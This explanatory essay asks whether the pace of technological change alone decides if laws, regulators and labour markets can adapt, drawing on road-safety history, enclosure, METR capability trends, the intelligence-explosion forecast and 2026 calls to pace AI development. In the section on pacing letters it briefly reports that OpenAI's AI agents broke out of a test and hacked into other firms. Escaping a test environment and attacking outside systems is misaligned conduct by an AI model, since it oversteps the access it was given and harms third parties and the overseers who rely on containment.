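# Does the speed of technological change alone decide whether institutions can adapt?

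## What it means for institutions to keep up

When a technology changes what people do, the laws, agencies, schools and markets that developed around the old ways can start to work badly. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have asked for about a century why some of these institutions catch up and others do not. A common answer is that institutions can manage slow change but not fast change. Legal scholars call their version of this worry the pacing problem, and rapid progress in artificial intelligence has revived public debate about it.

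An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and the bodies that apply them, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court, a school system or a labour market. In British road safety, for example, the rules include speed limits, driving tests and insurance requirements, and the police, the courts and the licensing authorities apply them. In 1903 Parliament required drivers to hold a licence, but they could buy one without showing that they could drive. By 1934 Britain had more than two million motor vehicles, and crashes killed over 7,000 people that year. A driving test became compulsory in 1935. In recent years, with around 40 million vehicles, crashes have killed about 1,600 people a year.

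*Adaptation* is a change in an institution that lets it keep doing its job, or do a new one, when conditions change. The driving test is an example, but many institutional changes are not adaptations. In 1930, for instance, Parliament abolished the speed limit for private cars, and five years later it had to bring one back for built-up areas.

The *rate of change* is how much conditions change per unit of time, and the *magnitude* is the total change. Going from no cars to 40 million vehicles is the same magnitude whether it takes 20 years or 120, but the rate over 120 years is a sixth as high. People often confuse the two because fast changes also tend to be large, so an institution that seems to have failed because change was fast may have failed because it was large. The *adaptation lag* is the gap between a change in conditions and an adequate response. It can be a gap in time, like the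 32 years between the driving licence and the driving test, or a gap in fit, as when a test suited to empty roads stays in force on crowded ones. *Response speed* is how quickly an institution closes that gap.

The American sociologist William Ogburn described the problem early on, in *Social Change* (1922), and called it "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (tools, machines, buildings) from adaptive culture, the laws and customs by which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture usually changes first. His best-known example was the factory accident. Machinery had been injuring American workers in large numbers since about 1870, but most states passed compensation laws only after 1910, so injured workers and their families bore the cost for about forty years.

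Ogburn thought the lag depended on more than pace. He counted the division of society into groups among its causes, since the people who feel the need for a new rule may not be the people who can make it. When he restated the theory in 1957, he said a lag can open because one part of a culture changes earlier than another or because it changes to a greater degree.

### Three speeds

A technology can improve quickly while hardly anyone uses it. An electric car passed 100 kilometres an hour in 1899, when very few people in Britain owned a car of any kind. *Improvement* is how fast a technology gets better, and *diffusion* is how fast its use spreads. The speed at which an institution responds is separate from both.

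The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers all three for AI. On improvement, it reports that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Diffusion was quick but uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In response, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions began to turn such practices into law, but most risk management stayed voluntary. Although the models were much the same everywhere, a school system in a high-use country faced a different rate of change from one in a low-use country.

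The gap between how fast a technology improves and how fast it spreads is probably widest for machines that act in the physical world. Liu (2026) points out in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that robots running on general AI models need capital, safety certification and a redesigned workplace before anyone can use them, so they may spread more slowly than their abilities grow. Once those requirements are met, though, a software update could improve every installed machine at once.

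Most institutions, such as schools and labour ministries, deal with a technology as people use it, so the progress of AI models does not by itself prove that they cannot cope. The exceptions are cases where a handful of users is enough to do the harm, such as a serious cyberattack. In those cases, better models alone can change the conditions a regulator faces.

### Three versions of the speed-alone claim

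The *speed-alone claim* is the claim that the rate of technological change by itself determines whether institutions adapt. People who make it may mean any of three things, and different evidence would count against each.

On the *prediction version*, the rate of change is enough to predict whether institutions will keep up. Someone who knows how fast car ownership is rising in a country can say whether that country will get its road deaths under control, without knowing anything about its police, courts or politics. Pairs of cases with the same rate but different outcomes would refute this. One pair might be due to chance, but it would be hard to attribute many pairs to chance if their outcomes varied with administrative capacity or the total size of the change.

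The stricter *threshold version* says that there is one critical rate of change below which all institutions cope and above which all fail. Evidence that institutions have different critical rates would refute it, for example if one failed under a slower change than others had survived. Mathematicians have shown that particular systems can have their own critical rates, which is a much weaker claim than a single rate for all.

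In the *ratio version*, which is the most defensible, only the ratio of the rate of change to the institution's response speed matters, so a fast regulator can cope with a pace of change that would overwhelm a slow one. Suppose that new technology adds two units a year to the gap between rules and conditions, and that a regulator closes a tenth of the gap each year. The gap settles at twenty units, where the tenth that the regulator closes equals the two units that technology adds. If both speeds double, the gap still settles at twenty.

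Cases with equal ratios and unequal outcomes would refute the ratio version, and they might be found where changes differ in size. If the whole change amounts to only five units, the gap can never exceed five, whatever the ratio, so the size of the change matters too. Power might also matter, if the groups that control an institution prefer the old rules. A defender can reply that such an institution simply has a slow response speed, but if every failure counts as proof of slowness, no evidence could ever count against the claim. The ratio version is therefore testable only if someone measures response speed beforehand, for instance from the time that earlier reforms took. Even if it is correct, the speed of technology does not alone decide whether institutions can adapt, because the ratio also depends on how fast the institution responds.

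### Measuring the lag

Liu offers one way to make such measurements. Liu defines *governance lag* as the delay and the mismatch in capability between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences. It has three parts. *Observational lag* is the time until a technology's deployment and effects become reliably visible. *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until support reaches the people affected.

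All three lags occurred in Britain's regulation of driving. The government began its national count of road deaths in 1926, more than twenty years after it began to license drivers (observational lag). Another nine years passed before it made the driving test compulsory (institutional lag). Until Parliament made third-party insurance compulsory in 1930, the injured bore the costs of a crash whenever the driver at fault could not pay (distributive lag). The insurance requirement came before the test, which is consistent with Liu's remark that the lags often occur in sequence but need not.

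In Liu's example, mobile robots take over carrying goods in a warehouse while workers still pick, pack and check them. Employment statistics record whether a person has a job but generally miss which tasks the job contains, so they don't show this change, even as hours and wages come under pressure. A ministry that reacted to every mass layoff within days would still be far behind on changes like this. Liu therefore pairs the time intervals with measures of coverage, such as the share of deployments that standardised reports include.

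Liu measures the time until a substantive response, meaning one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

This is a proposal for measurement, which Liu has not yet applied to a sector. Liu also does not claim that institutional lag determines the outcome. In Weimar Germany, unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. Liu treats institutional lag there as one contributing factor, alongside fiscal constraints, social conflict and an already vulnerable political order, and presents the case as an illustration rather than a prediction.

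### How fast AI is changing

The most quoted figure for the speed of AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *time horizon* as the length of task that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve of success against human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are. It does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours.

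The horizon has grown exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the starting year. On the task suite that METR (2026) released in January, it was 89 days from 2024 onward and about 196 days from 2019 onward. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March. The website Globaia, which redraws METR's data, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward and a frontier of roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That last value exceeds 16 hours, the point above which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

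METR published newer evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but judgement lagged. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

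A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is fairly reassuring for a question about rates. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

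A harder problem is that a constant doubling time for AI time horizons need not mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

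The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. The best score had reached 174 by November 2026, according to Globaia's chart. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found on several measures is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and may not extend to other work.

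The newest evidence of a further acceleration concerns a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and unreleased models. Its central estimate, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia notes that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The estimate also measures only improvement inside one laboratory, not diffusion.

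AI appears less capable when measured on everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from internal company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment). Projections from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening. But ability can be low and still rise quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, though success varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

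The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* turns this difficulty into a general objection. To say that AI is speeding up, one needs a scale on which each added unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat, and no measure of AI capability has that property. "Twice as fast" therefore always depends on which measure someone chose. Institutions can partly avoid this objection because they can use narrower measures. A labour ministry, for example, needs to know the rate at which employers hand over tasks in the sectors it covers, which doesn't require a universal scale of machine ability. Liu finds that no widely adopted public framework yet supplies this figure for robots.

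## The case that speed decides

Those who think speed decides whether institutions can adapt usually start with the people who have to adjust. A farm labourer who loses his work needs time to find another trade, and a legislature needs time to learn what has happened and agree on a rule. If technology changes faster than they can respond, help comes only after people have been harmed.

### Enclosure and the Crown

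The economic historian Karl Polanyi made this argument about enclosure in England in *The Great Transformation* (1944). From the late fifteenth century, landlords hedged off open fields and commons, and many of them turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land. Where landlords kept growing crops on it, employment held up and the food supply grew. Where they switched to sheep, villagers lost their homes and their work. Some of them found work in the growing wool trade, but nothing guaranteed that new jobs would appear as fast as old ones disappeared.

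From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown fought depopulation with laws and royal courts. Landlords got round the laws by putting their own servants on juries, or by driving a single furrow across a pasture so that it passed for ploughland. Enclosure eventually prevailed, and nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws had been useless. Polanyi thought they had mistaken the purpose, because a policy that fails to stop a trend may still slow it down. He wrote that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". People often cannot choose the direction, but they may be able to slow the change. He argued that whether the dispossessed could adjust without lasting harm depended mainly on the rate, and that the answer in every case depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment".

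That is the ratio version of the speed-alone claim, though "often" and "mainly" leave room for other causes. Polanyi credits the Crown with slowing enclosure, steering it onto a less destructive course, and relieving its victims. He also argues that only a market economy can be relied on to produce replacement jobs, and that Tudor England did not have one. How fast people could adjust therefore depended on the institutions around them.

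His evidence is weaker than his argument. He gives no figures for how fast enclosure went or how fast it would have gone without the Crown, and he concedes that the laws never seriously obstructed it. Perhaps a small delay was enough, or perhaps poor relief accounted for most of the effect, but he does not separate the two.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, writes that rapid change destroys old safety nets and creates new needs before people have built new safety nets. One of his examples is Russia after communism, where the economy shrank by almost half and the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%. But Stiglitz also blames the reformers for freeing markets before the state had the laws to support them. He is criticizing the order of the reforms as well as their pace, and slower reforms in the same order might also have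 failed.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars applied the argument to the law. In their 2011 version of the pacing problem, technologies such as genetics, robotics and nanotechnology are advancing faster than any before them, while procedure holds up government oversight. An American agency that wants to issue a major rule must analyse its costs, invite and answer comments, and expect a lawsuit. The process can take years. Lawyers call this hardening of procedure *ossification*. If it gets worse, the gap between law and technology grows even when technology advances at a constant pace.

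The scholars proposed either slowing the technology or making oversight faster and more adaptable. The second remedy makes sense only if response speed can change, so their claim is also about the ratio between the two speeds. The regulator in the earlier example, which closed a tenth of the gap each year, faced a steady gap of twenty units. If ossification cuts that share to a twentieth, the gap settles at forty, as it would if the technology had doubled its speed. A growing gap therefore does not prove that technology has accelerated. Other lawyers go further, arguing that rules can fit a new technology badly however slowly it arrives.

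### A century in ten years

The boldest form of the argument comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper asks the reader to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 took place in the ten years after 1925.

On the compressed calendar, each event comes a tenth as long after the start of 1925 as it really did. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima in early 1927, three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis moves from October 1962 to late 1928, when the world has had nuclear weapons for less than two years, and it shrinks from 13 days to 31 hours. In 1962, President Kennedy took about six days between seeing photographs of the Soviet missiles and announcing a naval blockade, and in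 that time his advisers moved away from an immediate air strike. With the calendar compressed, he has about fifteen hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but human thinking and the schedules of institutions do not. If everything ran ten times as fast, including thought and conversation, people would just live through the same history sooner. A tenfold speedup in technology alone is like living at the old pace of technology but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

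One example of a rigid schedule is the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that it must give at least 15 days' notice of advisory meetings. This may be why its advisers did not meet to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results in 2020. In a world moving ten times as fast, a 15-day wait would matter as much as a 150-day wait does now.

This thought experiment isolates speed well because it keeps the magnitude of the change fixed, but it is weaker as evidence about institutions in general. In the missile crisis, a few men had to make one decision under pressure from an adversary, with no chance to correct a serious mistake. A legislature, by contrast, can change a bad speed limit the following year.

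### The calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress in a decade is likely once AI can do the work of human researchers. They use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

*g* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *A* the level it has reached, *S* the amount of research effort and *α* a constant. They set *λ* at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 68%, since some of them duplicate each other's work. They set *β* at 2.4, so ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The calculation then takes four steps.

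1. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year. At that pace, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, and improves about three and a half times over a century.
2. Fitting the same improvement into a decade requires growth ten times as fast. To reach that rate at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. To stay at that rate while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it about 29 times in ten years.
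4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of about 620 times.

By one calculation, if effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year, an increase of about a thousandfold over the decade.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5 times and the models become about ten times as efficient to run. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human research effort. Even so, there would be ten million times as much of it by the end of that decade, and the decade would bring more than three hundred years of progress at the present rate. The web version says AI will probably match human research effort within the next two decades.

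The largest doubt is whether thinking can replace experiments. Drug trials take time however clever their designers are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that average progress can be very fast even if some fields stall, and that abundant AI labour would get much more out of each experiment. But in a footnote they try a less generous formula, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then produces growth of 19.6% a year, which is above the footnote's figure of about 15% for achieving a century of progress in a decade. They accept that the case "no longer seems clear" once they also allow for ideas getting harder to find.

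The result therefore depends heavily on the shape of the formula. The value of *λ* is an assumption, and economists estimated *β* from a period in which research effort grew about twentyfold. Applying both to a ten-million-fold increase takes them far beyond the data.

Even if the forecast is right, it does not show that speed alone would stop institutions from adapting. Three centuries of progress in a decade is a much larger change than one century of progress, as well as a faster one, and institutions could fail to adapt because of its size. The forecast is also an average across fields, so some institutions could face far more change than others. If mathematics and software advance quickly while medicine stalls, a drug regulator might notice little, while a computer security regulator might face several centuries of change at once.

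MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with faster progress, though they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They want governments to prepare, partly by reforming slow institutions beforehand. They too hold the ratio version, and in theirs people can raise the response speed to some extent before the change arrives.

### Laws that take years

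The second *International AI Safety Report* describes a milder mismatch that already exists. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Their example is the use of *training compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, to decide which models need stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it calculate for longer when it answers a question, which the threshold does not count. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model built to use this method.

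Speed explains only part of this. If developers had kept improving their models through ever larger training runs, the threshold would have kept covering the most capable ones, however fast they grew. It became a poorer guide because improvements started to come from a different kind of source, and that change could have undermined the rule even at a much slower pace. The slow legislative process also mattered, because it left almost no time between the rule taking effect and the new method arriving.

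Bengio and colleagues also describe an *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may lock in a rule that does not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse because studies of a model's effects take time, and by the time researchers finish, people may be using a different model.

But the mismatch with legislation is only one of ten challenges that Bengio and colleagues describe. Three others are that companies withhold information about their training data, that outsiders often bear the harm, and that a system built in one country can do damage in another. Slower progress would leave all three in place. Bengio and colleagues therefore hold none of the three versions of the speed-alone claim, although supporters of the claim could fairly cite their account of legislation.

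### Asking for time

In 2026 several people who build AI began to argue that its development might have to slow down. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Taken alone, the comparison comes close to the prediction version, which holds that knowing how fast AI is moving is enough to know that politics will fail.

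*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), who counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, the signatories worry about intense competition combined with faster progress as AI automates AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

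News coverage differed on what the signatories wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a plea to slow down so that safety and security could catch up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a request for tools to slow development if necessary. The wording of the request supports Nolan. The blogger thezvi, who endorses the letter, also stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it does not call for a change of pace now. The signatories were asking for the ability to gain time later or, in Polanyi's terms, for someone to be able to choose the rate.

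Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason that month, after his company's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other firms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers may have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". He meant time for everyone who has to live with the technology, including banks, hospitals and ordinary users.

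In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree on a common framework for pacing and to cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems. Although these legislators had already passed laws, they still thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

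About a week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he had two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could push progress beyond what people can understand and control. The second was that the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown how badly such systems can behave.

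He wanted to spend the time on running AI companies more carefully, giving models reliable values, working out what happens inside them, and testing them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers used the time to advance this work. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators worked.

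Amodei's delay of a year or two would help laboratories much more than legislatures. The EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into the AI Act, so the delay would be too short to pass even one law of similar size. It could still help researchers who study models a good deal, because a year is a long time in their work.

His argument also depends on a level of capability rather than a rate of change. The safety work has to be finished before models become dangerous. Slowing development is one way to achieve that, and starting the work two years earlier would have been another.

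By November, Amodei (2026) had shifted his emphasis, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If they do, speed alone does not settle the outcome. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts but does not show that careful work can make the risks very small. If thezvi is right, extra time is worth less than Amodei supposes, because developers might spend it on methods that do not work.

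### If institutions can speed up too

Most of these arguments depend heavily on the assumption that institutions will keep responding at about their present speed. If technology advances ten times as fast and the regulator in the example still closes only a tenth of the gap each year, the gap grows from 20 units towards 200. If the regulator learned to close half of the gap each year, it would hold the gap at 40, which is twice the original gap but may be survivable.

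The size of the gap also depends on how long the burst lasts. If a burst of the same speed lasts only ten years, the gap facing the unreformed regulator reaches about 137 rather than 200.

The FDA is only a partly convincing example of rigidity, because it can act quickly when the need is obvious. It authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the company applied, while an ordinary review takes most of a year. The agency gained some of that speed by requiring less evidence than it does for full approval. Officials or legislators could also shorten the 15-day notice period that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention.

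Human thinking is harder to speed up than a schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI advisers could help officials significantly, and they urge governments to remove rules that get in the way of using them, but they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decisions. Some things can also be learned only by waiting. No software would let an education ministry find out in a month whether a new way of teaching children to read still helps them ten years later.

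The premise that institutions respond slowly matters most when they can't recover from a first mistake. An institution that learns by trial and error can correct a bad rule on road safety, but it may not get a second attempt if someone uses a new weapon or seizes power with the help of AI, two of the dangers that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse. In such cases even a quick reaction may come too late, and the outcome depends on the rules and safeguards already in place.

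Weak institutions may also be one reason that change is rapid, which makes it difficult to treat speed as the cause and institutional failure as the effect. If Polanyi is right, the Tudor Crown could slow enclosure because it had courts, officials and the will to oppose powerful landowners. When it lost a contest with them in the mid-sixteenth century, Parliament repealed the laws against enclosure. The rate of change therefore depended partly on who held power. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for similar control over AI, which suggests that they thought nobody yet had enough of it.

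## The case that adoption, not invention, sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a better AI model changes little until people have built products with it and rearranged their work around those products, which takes decades. They therefore think that warnings about speed, which usually rest on how fast models improve, are based on the wrong measure. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, not that it is unimportant.

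If adoption sets the pace, most institutions face much slower change than charts of AI progress suggest. The regulator in the earlier example had to deal with two units of new technology a year. That rate would depend on how quickly people take up the technology, so even a sudden leap in what models can do would leave the gap at about twenty.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Adoption* happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms, customs and laws to change.

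Narayanan and Kapoor see a speed limit at each stage. Invention depends on costly hardware and on researchers who tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say adoption would still set the pace even if progress in methods sped up without bound.

Innovation is slow where developers have to improve a product through real-world use and mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more places and collect data for further improvements. That loop has taken more than two decades because developers could not safely speed it up by putting thousands of unreliable cars on the road. Offices present a milder version of the problem because much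 of their workers' knowledge is not written down, so developers may have to learn it again in each industry or even each firm.

A warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why laboratory tests are a poor substitute for evidence from actual use. The health-records company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made.

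People adopt new technology only as fast as their habits change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Diffusion can be even slower because it needs many people to act together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are clear.

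Each stage also has to wait for the others. Developers learn what to fix only after people have used a product, and cautious users adopt it only after bolder ones have built a track record. With electricity, computers and the internet, this cycle took several decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. That would give governments and firms time to see problems coming and many chances to intervene.

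The argument works best for an organisation that adopts the technology itself. Buying a new tool will not overwhelm a hospital that must retrain its staff before using it. But many institutions have to deal with other people's adoption. A school can refuse to buy any AI product and still have pupils who do their homework with chatbots.

### Forty years of electric motors

The main precedent is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to supply half. Factory productivity surged only in the 1920s, nearly forty years after Edison's station opened.

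The delay came largely from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft, which saved them little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and new ways of training and managing workers, and an owner with a sound old factory had little reason to scrap it. Electricity also had to become cheaper.

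The forty-year delay with electric motors is good evidence that a technology can be available for decades before it changes much, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take. Firms will probably have to reorganise work around AI as they did around motors, but they can run a chatbot on computers they already own and do not have to wait for a building to wear out. If old buildings and expensive power caused much of the delay, AI could spread a good deal faster.

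### Jobs and attacks

Readers can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm about jobs without accepting their case for calm about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which took up their claim that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the car. He agreed with them about work, noting that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But he thought that AI could quickly become dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that governments might need extraordinary powers to keep some products off the market.

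Kapoor and Narayanan answered him that month in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explained that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, since a firm cannot replace its accountants with AI until someone has built the product, reorganised the office and satisfied the regulator. An attacker does not have to reorganise anything, so their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

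Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is cybersecurity. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The early internet went less smoothly, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They want governments to help these organisations test their defences, to reward people who report flaws, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

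Their own estimate leaves much less time for this than decades. They put the models anyone can get hold of at most a few months behind the most capable ones, and argue from this that restrictions on AI companies gain little time. But it also means that a hospital may have only months between the first model that can break into its systems and the day criminals can use one like it.

They also admit that American government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience requires legislators to approve funding, agencies to cooperate and someone to warn local organisations quickly, and they write that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure have weakened the state's ability to do these things. On safety, they come close to the ratio version of the speed-alone claim, because attackers' abilities improve within months and the outcome depends heavily on how fast defenders and governments can respond.

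### What the adoption figures measure

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage of his framework to a kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, trials with professionals measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure later adaptation. People who use evidence about one stage to judge another can easily get the pace wrong.

One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20% three years after their launch. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and most people used AI so rarely that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

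The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of firms would say yes by early 2031, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. The survey counts a firm that drafts one advertisement with AI the same as a firm that runs all its customer service on it. It also counts a corner shop the same as a bank, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI may be much higher.

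ChatGPT's adoption looks much faster when measured by user numbers. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart shows other well-known services taking much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this was a burst of curiosity, and that the number had only doubled a year later. Their reply is much weaker now, because growth picked up again and OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But that figure counts anyone who opens the product at least once in a week, whether to plan a birthday party or to write a legal contract, so it doesn't measure how much people use it or what they use it for.

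Revenue is a better measure of commitment, since people rarely keep paying for something out of curiosity. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, growing far faster than the share of firms using AI in the Census survey. Existing customers may be using AI much more heavily, but the comparison is rough because much of the revenue comes from consumers and from outside the United States. Revenue also doesn't measure whether customers' own output has improved.

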